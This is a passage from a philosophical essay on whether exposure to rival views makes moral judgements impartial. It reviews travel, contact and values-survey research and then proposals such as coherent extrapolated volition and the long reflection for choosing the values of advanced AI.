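Psychologists who study foreign travel can compare people from the same society, and some have found a result that neither the argument from exposure nor the argument from milieu predicts. In *The Dark Side of Going Abroad*, Lu, Quoidbach and colleagues (2017) argued that people who have experienced many countries tend to become moral relativists, who think that right and wrong depend on culture, and that this makes them more willing to cheat. They ran eight studies with more than 2,200 participants and distinguished breadth of experience, the number of countries, from depth, the time spent abroad.

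| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215 French-speaking school students | One month before going abroad, then 6 and 12 months after arriving | 30.1%, 46.1% and 47.7% cheated on word puzzles |
| 2 | 171 American university students | Wrote about a day abroad, a day in their home town or a supermarket trip | Average die roll they reported, for $1 a point: 5.25, 4.55 and 4.62 |
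| 3 | 611 French-speaking adults | Number of countries visited | About 4% more cheating on a quiz per country |
| 4 | 551 business students | Countries lived in, and months abroad | 0.06 points more willing to negotiate dishonestly per country, on a seven-point scale; no separate effect of months |
| 5 | 153 Americans, online | Wrote about a trip to several countries or a long stay in one | 26.8% and 12.2% cheated on word puzzles |
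| 6 | 199 Americans, online | Countries visited, and months abroad | 0.06 points more relativist per country, on a seven-point scale; no separate effect of months |
| 7 | 202 business students | Countries lived in, and months abroad | 0.07 points more willing to negotiate dishonestly and 0.11 points more relativist per country; no effect of months |
| 8 | 109 people at an American university | Wrote about a trip to several countries or a long stay in one | Claimed 1.77 and 0.38 more number puzzles than they had solved |

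These travellers moved away from the morality they grew up with, but they did not become impartial as the argument from exposure predicts. If the port resident keeps only the rules that every challenger accepts, a rule against lying for money should be among the last she gives up, since hardly any doctrine permits such lying. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that people who see many moral codes stop regarding any of them as binding. Such a person is impartial between doctrines in a thin sense, but if she cheats, she becomes less impartial between persons because she favours herself.

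Kohlberg noticed something similar in the 1960s, when some American college students began to say that morality was only a matter of opinion. He later interpreted this as a transition between Stages 4 and 5. On that view, people who cheat after travelling widely have learned that their values are local but have not yet found a higher standard. Lu and colleagues did not measure stages, so their results can't test this explanation. However, the average participant in their third study was nearly 36, which is late for a transition Kohlberg saw in college students.

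The effects are small, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. In the fourth study, a student who had lived in five more countries than a classmate would score about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale, and the number of countries accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation between students. Four of the studies only compare people who had already travelled more with people who had travelled less. Lu and colleagues controlled for factors such as age, personality and how corrupt people's home countries were, and in some studies for income or education. They could not control for whatever else leads some people to travel to more countries, which might include a taste for bending rules.

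The first study avoids this difficulty by following the same students over time, but it has no comparison group that stayed at home. The students also grew older, and those who returned to the task may have realised that nobody checked their answers. Many students dropped out. The reported statistics imply that only about 80 gave usable answers in each round, and just 49 completed all three. Lu and colleagues infer from the last two rounds that a longer stay adds nothing, but nearly half of the students went abroad for only six months, so their stay had ended before the last round.

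The second, fifth and eighth studies randomly assigned only which experience people wrote about, and all the participants had already been abroad. These studies can therefore show that remembering several countries makes people cheat more in the next few minutes, but not that visiting them changed anyone's morals. In the fifth study, 19 of 71 people cheated in one group and 10 of 82 in the other. In the eighth, the groups' relativism scores differed by only 0.29 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participants also answered the questions about relativism after they had the chance to cheat, so taking a dollar they had not earned may have made relativism more attractive to some of them.

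The data from the second study raise a separate concern. Francesca Gino co-wrote the paper, and in 2023 a Harvard inquiry concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Four of her co-authors responded on Many Co-Authors' *Living #52*, a page where her collaborators record who handled the data. Two say she was involved in collecting the data for this study, and three say they never had the raw data. None says she collected data for the other seven studies, although one says he does not know. Lu adds there that other researchers have replicated the findings with different methods, citing two papers.

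*How Multicultural Experiences Influence Malevolent Creativity* (2024) fits the same pattern. Students with foreign experience came up with more original ideas for profiting at someone else's expense than students without it, though the two groups may already have differed before one went abroad.

A long stay in one country may have a different effect. In *The shortest path to oneself leads around the world*, Adam, Obodaru and colleagues (2018) found that people who had lived abroad had a clearer sense of who they were, and that this depended on how long they had lived abroad, not on how many countries they had lived in. Three members of the team had also worked on the cheating studies. The researchers attribute the effect to reflection about which values are really one's own and which merely come from one's home culture. That is much closer to what the port resident should be doing than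 anything in the cheating studies. But a clear sense of oneself is not impartiality, and a person can reflect in this way and decide that putting relatives first is one of the values that are really her own.

### Reading opponents and meeting them

Experimenters can change whose opinions people read more easily than they can send people abroad at random. In late 2017 Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random selection of respondents $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Participants weren't told in advance that it would repost messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side, 24 of them a day. The researchers offered further payments to encourage participants to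 read the messages and answer questions about them.

Participants responded to ten policy statements before and afterwards, and Bail and colleagues combined the responses into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. The estimated effect on those who answered every question about the messages was 0.60 points, but this group had only 53 people. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but the change could easily have been due to chance.

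Mill expected something like this from partisans. But participants only read their opponents' messages, and nobody asked them to defend a view or reply to an objection. The messages also came from prominent people, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues could not identify why Republicans' views shifted. They acknowledge that seeing more political content of any kind might have caused the shift, and they warn against generalising beyond partisans who use Twitter often.

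Other experiments have had more positive results. The economist Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. He reported in 2021 that reading news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party but did not detectably change their political opinions.

People changed their opinions much more when they met in person and had help. In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefing papers, talked in small moderated groups, and questioned experts and politicians. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 per cent. A comparison group of 844 people who stayed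 at home changed their opinions much less.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the argument from exposure, because the participants had to listen to objections and respond. Attendance was voluntary, though, so those who came may have been unusually willing to listen. The weekend also combined information, moderators and pleasant company, and it is hard to know which mattered. The organisers chose the briefing papers and the experts, so they decided in advance which doctrines deserved a hearing.

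In experiments published in 2022, the American political scientists Santoro and Broockman tested the effect of conversation by pairing strangers from opposing parties for video calls on randomly assigned topics. People who described their perfect day to each other liked the other party's supporters much more afterward, although the effect faded. Conversations about why each person supported their own party had no such effect. If this holds more widely, a port resident may warm to a missionary over dinner, while arguing with him may do little to make her like him. Liking him might make her more willing to hear his doctrine, though she might still not reason about it impartially.

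Contact can also change some behaviour without consistently changing attitudes. In Iraq, the political scientist Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christians displaced by Islamic State to all-Christian football teams or to teams that included Muslims. According to her 2020 paper, Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, and to still be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not noticeably more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, and their attitudes towards Muslims in general did not change consistently. They became fairer towards the Muslims they played football with, which is a real gain, but narrower than impartiality between persons.

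### Separating exposure from the people who seek it

Comparisons between societies, like Snarey's, are the least able to isolate the effect of exposure, because a port differs from a village in many other ways. They also average over the disagreements within each society, and Wainryb, in *Moral lives across cultures*, objects to treating people as "exchangeable copies" of their neighbours. Surveys of travellers within one society remove some of these differences, but researchers can adjust only for the traits they measured. Following the same people before and after a trip controls for their stable traits, but researchers can't separate the effects of the trip from those of growing up unless they also follow similar people who stayed at home.

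Random assignment separates the effect of exposure from the effect of wanting it, but experimenters can usually assign only mild exposure, such as a month of messages or a season of football. The argument from milieu is largely about upbringing, which is over long before people take part in these experiments, and nobody can randomly assign infants to grow up in a village or a port.

Pakistan had more applicants for the pilgrimage to Mecca than places, so it allocated visas by lottery. The economists David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed about 1,600 people who had applied for the 2006 pilgrimage and compared the winners with the losers. Both groups had wanted to go, so differences between them could not come from the kind of person who applies. Their 2009 paper reported that pilgrims believed more strongly in equality and harmony between ethnic groups, between Muslim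 sects and between religions. Pilgrims were also more accepting of education and jobs for women.

This is probably the best evidence that contact with foreigners can make people's moral views more impartial between persons. Clingingsmith and colleagues attribute the change mainly to mixing with Muslims from all over the world. But the lottery can't separate the effect of mixing from that of the religious experience, because every winner had both. Pilgrims also prayed and fasted more, and gave up some local customs, such as the use of amulets, in favour of practices that Muslims share worldwide. They had left a provincial setting for a cosmopolitan one with its own doctrine, and they came home having adopted more of it. The comparison also covers only people who applied, and a villager with no wish to travel might respond quite differently to the same crowd.

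## Whether agreement between societies shows impartiality

Societies have argued with, copied and conquered one another for centuries, so a defender of the argument from exposure could treat this history as a much longer experiment than a pilgrimage of a few weeks. If societies that began with opposed doctrines have moved towards the same morality, perhaps they lost local prejudices in the process. The port resident needed roughly this kind of evidence to trust the port over the village.

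### Huemer's argument from history

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that societies have become more liberal because liberalism is correct. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Its commitment to equality is close to impartiality between persons.

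Huemer cites the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He also notes that medieval authorities executed people for offences such as stealing cabbages, and that torture was an accepted way to investigate witchcraft. Every country has now outlawed slavery. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

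He doubts that this is an accident, because the changes all fit one coherent outlook, have run in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. They also came too fast for biological evolution. Racial segregation, for example, was law in parts of the United States until the 1960s, and genetic change in that decade can't explain its end. Explaining the changes one at a time, for instance by saying that slavery suited farming better than industry, would require other explanations for women's suffrage and the decline of torture, and it would be a coincidence that all these causes pushed the same way.

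Huemer thinks moral reformers drive the process. Some people are a little less biased by custom than their neighbours. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century that governments should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists. Reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and more often hold influential positions, and the next generation can then go further. This is a good reply to the argument from milieu, because even if almost everyone's moral views come almost entirely from their culture, the culture itself may have a reliable way of improving them. Huemer compares this to his knowledge that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, which he also took from his culture.

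He adds that liberal beliefs do not look like products of bias. Evolution or culture could easily lead people to think that their own group is superior or their own children matter more, but it is harder to see why either would lead them to think that everyone is equal. By this reasoning, "relatives first" is probably an inherited bias, and so is the port resident's permission to favour her own children, which she kept because nobody objected to it.

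It is difficult to identify the less biased people. Huemer accepts that nobody can show that a culture is reliable by appealing to the moral beliefs it taught them. But we can see Locke as correcting an error only if we already hold some liberal beliefs. Intelligence and social position would be more independent signs of lower bias, but they also fit reformers whom Huemer would not want to include. In the early twentieth century, many professors and doctors campaigned for the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit. Huemer could call this a setback, since he never claims that progress is smooth, but he would then have to explain how to tell setbacks from progress without relying on present-day values.

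### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, accepts that societies have become more liberal but explains this without appealing to moral truth. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or killed, and they resist when they can. In every nomadic hunter-gatherer society anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take orders from one another, and everyone has to share the meat of large animals. Cofnas therefore thinks people lived by fairly liberal rules within their own groups for most of human history. Hierarchies returned with farming, because large, organised farming societies destroyed or absorbed their neighbours. Since then ordinary people have been regaining their position, but slowly, because a king's army is much harder to resist than one bully in a small band.

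One group's success can inspire another. In 1780 an enslaved woman known as Bett, later Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. The men of the French Revolution also demanded equality, but denied it to women. If such men had recognised a moral truth, Cofnas asks, why did they fail to see that equality applied to others too? He thinks each group was more likely pursuing its own interests.

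In his account, prosperity extends liberal values further. Richer states are better at preventing violence, and people who rarely encounter violence become more sensitive to it and freer to sympathise with others. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, but Cofnas doubts that Americans disapprove of murder more than they used to. He also quotes a warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people among whom war causes about 42 per cent of male deaths. The warrior said his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies. They already wanted peace and lacked only a way to enforce it.

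Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth. Empathy evolved because it led animals to help relatives and partners who might help them in return. The philosopher Colin Marshall holds that people perceive moral truths through empathy, and Cofnas replies that moral realists have to show this. They could point out that arithmetic also depends on evolved abilities. But an animal that miscounts predators may be eaten, and it is hard to find a similar penalty for misjudging what a stranger deserves.

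Cofnas concludes that convergence alone supports neither realism nor anti-realism, because both can predict it. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* raises a similar problem for Michael Smith's appeal to past agreement on matters such as slavery. People can come to agree for reasons unrelated to rational debate, so a realist needs separate evidence that they agreed for the right reasons. Someone who accepts this can still believe in moral progress. *Moral Teleology*, for example, explains progress by cultural evolution and denies that realism can account for it.

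If Cofnas is right that rules improve because mistreated groups fight back, agreement between societies may not be impartial. The rules will mostly protect groups that can fight, which the infants of Athens could not do. Empathy partly makes up for this, since people have also become more concerned about animals, which cannot protest.

Agreement between societies is weaker evidence of impartiality towards foreigners. Cofnas notes that societies have moved much further towards equality among their own members than with outsiders. The United States spends less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 per cent thought the government spent too much on it and only 6 per cent too little. Someone could accept everything on which societies have clearly converged and still put a cousin ahead of a hungry foreigner.

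### Hanson on wealth and a world elite

The American economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, thinks wealth explains most of the shift toward liberal values that Huemer describes. People in richer nations hold more liberal values, nations become more liberal as they get richer, and unusually large increases in wealth go with unusually large increases in these values. Within a nation, however, people with more liberal values are not richer than their neighbours. Hanson infers that the wealth of a whole society changes its members' values, although he admits that nobody can fully explain how.

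Hanson also proposes ways to tell whether societies are learning moral truths. If they are, their views should change fastest when people gain relevant experience or think more carefully. Societies should also learn from each other, so moral learning could not explain much of the difference between them at any one time. Finally, a rational learner's estimates should not drift steadily in one direction. If a villager can foresee that next year he will think strangers deserve more, he should raise his estimate now. Hanson thinks wealth fits the history much better than learning does. But the point about drift is weaker than it looks, because Huemer does not claim that societies are rational learners. He thinks bias keeps people close to custom, so they correct their errors in small steps, which would produce a steady drift.

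More recently, Hanson has proposed that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, which then merged into a single dominant culture shared by the world's elites. His main worry is that this leaves few alternatives if the shared values turn out to be harmful. If he is right, agreement among elites is also weaker evidence of impartiality than it seems. A judge in Nairobi, an official in Seoul and a professor in São Paulo may agree about human rights because they went to similar universities and read the same books.

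This hypothesis lacks a clear measure of who belongs to the elite or how alike their values are. Officials in Beijing and Washington still disagree openly about elections and free speech. The hypothesis also fits awkwardly with Hanson's reply to Huemer, in which he doubted that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago and described recent history as "change, not convergence". Both claims could be true if elites have merged while whole populations have not, but he would need evidence about elites in particular.

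Even if elites in different societies share a culture, they may share it because they already agreed. A judge in Nairobi may have studied the arguments for human rights, found them convincing and then sought out people who thought the same way. Astronomers also share a culture, and this does not make their agreement about the planets suspicious. To discount the judge's opinion, we would need to know that she absorbed it from the culture rather than being convinced by the arguments.

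### Counting independent judges

Statisticians can calculate how much shared influences reduce the value of agreement. Suppose that 100 ports each estimate what share of spare money people should give to strangers, that there is a correct answer, and that the errors in the estimates all have the same variance, *v*. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of *v/n*, so it gets more accurate as more ports join.

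Now suppose that the errors of any two ports have a correlation of *r*, because the same merchants and missionaries visit them all. The error variance of the average is then

(*v/n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

To find how many independent judges would do equally well, we set this equal to *v* divided by their number. That gives an effective number of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 ports and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding 900 more ports would raise it only to 4.98, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 here. Five villages that made independent errors would be slightly better evidence than 1,000 connected ports. If the correlation fell to 0.05, the original 100 ports would count as nearly 17 independent judges.

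The formula requires the correlation between errors, which is hard to estimate in ethics. If people in all 100 ports answer "half", they may have found the right answer or made the same mistake. We could tell which if we already knew the right answer, but that is what we are using the ports to find. We can estimate the correlation only roughly from how much the ports trade and who taught whom, and even societies that have never met may share a parental bias.

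### Exchanging reasons or copying

Like the averaging models, this formula leaves out what people say to each other. Suppose people in one port have found that strangers usually repay help after a bad harvest, and people in another have found that gifts sent through village elders never reach widows. Once the two groups talk, each knows both facts, and their agreement rests on more evidence than either had alone.

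Contact can therefore make errors both more alike and smaller. Compare five isolated ports, whose errors are independent, with five ports in contact, whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. If contact leaves the typical error unchanged, the isolated ports have the more accurate average. The ports in contact do better if contact reduces the typical error by slightly more than a quarter, but with 100 ports in each group the reduction would have to be almost four fifths. Agreement reached through discussion can thus be better evidence than agreement reached in isolation, but only if people learn enough from the discussion to make up for their lost independence.

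To know whether societies that agree have learned anything, we have to distinguish exchanging reasons from imitation. One sign is how people treat cases that nobody has discussed with them. An imitator copies a rule together with its exceptions, while someone who understands the reason for the rule may see that an exception is unjustified. Freeman used a declaration of equality against slavery, although most of its supporters did not apply it to slaves. Cofnas is probably right that she was pursuing her own interests, but this explains why she sued, not why the court agreed with her. He suggests that a strong abolitionist movement had made the court receptive, which leaves open how much argument contributed to that movement.

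Another sign that someone has accepted a view for a reason, and not just copied it, is that he becomes less sure when the reason turns out to be bad. Suppose the villager agrees to share with strangers because the preacher tells him that they always repay. If he later learns that they seldom do, he should become less sure about sharing, unless he has found another reason. If he had only copied the preacher, he would not change his mind until the preacher did.

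It also matters which society influenced which. Good arguments can come from anywhere, so rich and powerful societies should sometimes change their minds because of poor and weak ones. If a village adopts a rich port's values but the port never adopts any of the village's, the villagers may be imitating the port because it is successful, or complying with people who control their trade. It would help to know whether the villagers kept the new values after the port lost its wealth.

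None of these signs is conclusive. A society that copies a rule can also copy the reasons for it, and a real reason may spread faster when a rich country offers it. Even when societies do exchange reasons, the problem raised by the argument from milieu remains, because two ports may persuade each other with arguments that only people in ports find convincing.

### Whether values are converging at all

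These arguments mostly assume that societies are becoming more alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers varied. They also measured how far each country was from the world median.

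Values diverged by both measures. The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions, most sharply on those about tolerance and personal freedom. The largest changes were increases of 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. The average change across all the questions was modest.

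Some of the countries that Jackson and Medvedev compare show that divergence can happen in different ways.

| Country | What the survey measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | People who named obedience as an important quality in children | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistan | The same | 32% | 49% |
| Canada | How justifiable people found homosexuality, from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Hong Kong | The same | 0.29 | 0.44 |

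Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions, which counts against Huemer's claim that the trend affects virtually every country. Canada and Hong Kong both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half because Canada changed faster. Huemer could say these countries are at different stages of the same change. Jackson and Medvedev themselves cite an earlier comparison of 18 countries that found a general shift towards values typical of rich Western countries. But countries moving in the same direction converge only if those behind eventually catch up.

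The survey also can't refute Huemer's longer history, because it began too late and covers the wrong topics. None of the seven questions with the greatest divergence is about slavery, torture or war. Societies may have converged on those matters and then diverged on sexuality and obedience. The divergence has also slowed. In 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, it increased between the first two decades but not detectably between the last two.

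The results count against explaining liberal values by wealth alone. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000, yet their views on homosexuality grew further apart. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that wealth may have made Western countries more liberal without doing the same in most others, though their data cannot establish what caused what. The survey samples whole populations, so it cannot rule out Hanson's hypothesis of a single elite culture. Another study that Jackson and Medvedev mention gives his hypothesis some support, because it found that more education goes with greater cultural similarity to the United States.

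Neighbouring countries have become more alike, and countries with similar religions also tend to share values. The simple formula for independent judges does not fit this pattern, because it assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated. If Sweden and Norway agree about what people owe to strangers, we learn less than if Sweden and Ghana agree.

Agreement inside a country may be an even poorer guide. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agree more with each other tend to differ more from the rest of the world. This may be partly arithmetic, because a country's average can be close to one end of a scale only if most of its people give similar answers. But Sweden and Norway have a strong consensus on one set of values, and China and Ghana on others. A citizen of any of these countries who asked only her compatriots could easily mistake their agreement for proof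 that she was right.

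## Proposals to derive values by reflection or aggregation

Some researchers want to avoid this mistake by working out what people would agree on after far more reflection than any society has done. Many of them are concerned with artificial intelligence, because they expect AI systems to become much more capable than people and somebody will have to decide what those systems should aim at. If an Athenian had built such a system and given it his city's values, it might have gone on protecting the custom of abandoning infants long after Athenians would have given it up.

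### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the best-known proposal of this kind, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". According to a later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would predict what everyone now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would then act only to the extent that most of these improved people wanted the same things.

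The AI does not intervene where they would want different things. Yudkowsky also thought that stopping the AI from doing something should take less agreement than making it steer the world in a particular direction. With better information, the villager and the preacher might both oppose letting a stranger starve so that a cousin can have a second coat. The AI would prevent that and let them divide the rest of the money as they do now.

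The proposal relies on the most ambitious form of the argument from exposure, because someone who has considered all the arguments has in effect met every possible challenger. It requires only that most people would agree, which avoids the port resident's problem, where one follower of D left her with no rules. The AI would still have less to act on where people would agree less.

However, leaving a matter alone favors existing customs. If people would go on disagreeing about whether the widow may speak at the headman's council, the AI does nothing, and she stays silent.

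Yudkowsky's conditions also reintroduce the influence of culture. The villager may wish he were more loyal to his family, and the preacher may wish he were less attached to his. Making each more the person he wishes he were would then push them apart. Imagining that they had grown up together would bring them closer, but this would be because, as the argument from milieu holds, people who share an upbringing tend to share its assumptions. Someone would also have to choose whether they grew up in the village or the port.

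### The long reflection

Other proposals would leave the thinking to real people and give them much more time. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, it should spend a long period working out what is valuable before it rearranges the universe. Ord suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years.

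This proposal relies on a long period of discussion instead of the port's twenty doctrines. Nobody has to predict what improved people would want, because people can see where the discussion leads. But a discussion lasting thousands of years would be a culture of its own. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that preventing irreversible change for so long would require something close to a world government. He thinks people could get so used to a static world of debate that they would see it as ideal and never end it. They would then have come to agree on at least one value without anyone having argued for it.

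The EA Forum entry raises the further difficulty that people can't cleanly separate making the world safe from deciding what to do with it. Measures that reduce the risk of destruction may also close off some futures, and choosing which ones to close off is the kind of decision people were supposed to make through reflection.

Agreement reached through a single worldwide discussion would also be weak evidence, as with the 1,000 connected ports. Agreement between communities that had reflected separately would be stronger evidence.

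### Whether reflection would bring people together

Both proposals would be more attractive if reflection tended to produce agreement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill conclude that it is unlikely that most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They assume that a good future is still possible, but that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so rough agreement would not be enough.

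Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, but they doubt that many people are like this. A man who feeds strangers because he cares about feeding strangers might carry on even if he learned that something else would be better, while someone with the motivation they have in mind would change course.

Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this doesn't show humanity is close to agreement, because these goods are useful for nearly any purpose. The villager and the preacher both want a good harvest, since grain can feed cousins as well as strangers, but they still have to decide how to use it. People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy,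 and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People may also agree as much as they do because they have not reflected very much. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. Two people who start with the same views would typically be about 14 steps apart after each takes 100 steps of equal length, and about 141 steps apart after 10,000.

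This result holds only if nothing pulls the walkers in any direction. If every step also took each of them a tenth of the way towards the right answer, the distance between them would level off at about three steps, however long they walked. But a shared prejudice with the same pull would keep them just as close. If the custom of the village pulled one walker and the custom of the port the other, they would end up some distance apart. The model therefore doesn't settle whether reflection leads to agreement. To show that it does, a defender of the argument from exposure would again need something like Peirce's "external permanency".

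Advanced AI could help people reflect by correcting their factual errors and pointing out flaws in their reasoning. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to reason about ethics better than any human can. But they note that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers the same way. They also describe a man whose situation is close to the villager's. While buying his partner a birthday present, he might suspect that after years of reflection he could no longer justify giving her interests special importance, but he would probably buy the present anyway.

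Great wealth might make people more generous, because once they have bought everything they want for themselves, there are still strangers to help. Evidence for this is weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma. They expect that if there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, most people would find them strange, and so might learn them without caring, or avoid learning them so as not to have to care. If there are no such truths, each person reflects from his own starting point and by his own standards, and it would be a coincidence if everyone reached the same conclusions. Even two people who both wanted as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest,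 including ones nobody has yet had.

The second half of the dilemma is persuasive about the precise agreement they are looking for. It is less persuasive about looser agreement, because people can agree about the second coat without sharing a theory of happiness, and many moral questions are more like that one. But rough agreement would not satisfy someone who hoped reflection would settle how to use a galaxy.

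### The choice of how to reflect

If people's conclusions depend on how they reflect, a proposal to follow their reflective values has to specify the method of reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of him would value. On this view, the idealised version's attitudes make things valuable, so he has no independent truth about value to discover. Some ways of changing a person's values, such as a blow to the head or brainwashing, clearly should not count as idealisation. Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the idealisation procedures that should count and finds problems with all of them.

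One proposal is to use a standard that applies to everyone, such as full information. Carlsmith says that a fully informed version of himself would be more like a god than a better-read Joe Carlsmith. He imagines a "galaxy Joe" whose brain is the size of a galaxy and who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe cannot explain the appeal, except that it is a bit like happiness, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith sees no clear way to tell whether this being has understood something precious or gone badly wrong. Full information also may not lead to a single outcome, because the order in which people learn things can affect what they conclude. Nor does it determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition when seeking reflective equilibrium.

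A person could instead use whatever procedure he now endorses. The villager might endorse reasoning the way his ancestors did, and never question what they took for granted. Or he might be torn between their way and the preacher's, and need a further procedure to choose between them.

The remaining option is to idealise a person by whichever procedure he would endorse afterwards. This test is circular and rules out very little, because anyone successfully brainwashed into new values can sincerely say that he came to recognise the truth through the brainwashing.

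Another of Carlsmith's examples is a problem for the argument from exposure. A novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If she must face every challenge to her doctrine, she has to read it, and afterwards she will be glad she did. If she refuses, she is protecting her doctrine from a challenge she expects it to fail. She cannot use the argument from exposure to decide whether the book would enlighten or corrupt her, because its only test is whether she can answer the challenge.

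Carlsmith allows that different procedures might lead to similar results, or at least to patterns worth respecting. For example, few of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. But he concludes that people can't just wait for some future self to tell them what to value. At some point they have to decide which processes and attitudes to treat as having authority over them.

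Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, distinguishes the setting in which people reflect from the strategy they use there. The setting might include unlimited time and a helpful AI. Someone with a conservative strategy starts with firm convictions and guards them, while someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions. Gloor thinks that either strategy can suit a person's circumstances, though the extremes seldom do. Even the most open-minded person must eventually become more conservative, or her reflection will never produce a result.

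Gloor doubts that there is one moral truth to find. He compares morality to athletic fitness, which a marathon runner and a sprinter can both pursue without either being mistaken about what it is. If there were one moral truth, a person reflecting on her values should form her convictions once she had learned enough to see it. On Gloor's view, nothing marks the right moment to stop exploring, and she has to make many other judgement calls, such as which arguments to hear and which advisers to trust. Small changes in these choices could lead the same person to different moral views. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined when even complete knowledge of her beliefs and psychology would not identify one set of values as hers. He doesn't think this is always a problem, since she may be content to leave some questions open.

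The argument from exposure favours the open-minded strategy, whereas the argument from milieu predicts that upbringing will affect which strategy a person uses. Gloor offers a little evidence for this prediction. He remarks informally that the ethical views of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, cluster by region and reflect what they happened to read first. Effective altruists value reflection highly and have mostly met the same rival theories, so his remark suggests that what people read first can affect their views even when they go on to read the alternatives.

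### Bargaining where people still disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which only some people reach the right view and then bargain with everyone else. They think a small minority might be enough, perhaps as few as one person in a million. Their position relies far less on the argument from exposure, because the minority never has to persuade the others.

Such bargains can work when people care about different things. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Annie might stop dropping litter if Bob starts recycling. On a larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good life might take our own galaxy and leave all the others to those who want as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The villager and the preacher could make a similar bargain if they became rich. The villager could take enough grain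 to feed all his cousins and leave the rest to the preacher, who can always find another hungry stranger.

Bargaining works badly when both sides want as much as possible of the same resources for incompatible purposes. For example, two people who each want all spare money spent on worshipping their own god can offer each other less than either could offer someone who cares about forests.

The parties can also threaten each other. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays him. If people devoted 1 per cent of all resources to carrying out such threats, and the harms counted 100 times as much as goods of the same size, the harms would outweigh the good done with the other 99 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied threats closely, and they are unsure whether any legal system could reliably prevent them.

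A bargain can leave everyone better off without being impartial between their doctrines. Suppose the villager owns a granary and the preacher owns one sack of seed. If they swapped doctrines but kept their property, they would strike a different bargain, and "relatives first" would fare worse. Property affects the result here as influence weights did in the averaging models. People with nothing to trade, such as the infants of Athens, get only what someone else is willing to trade for on their behalf.

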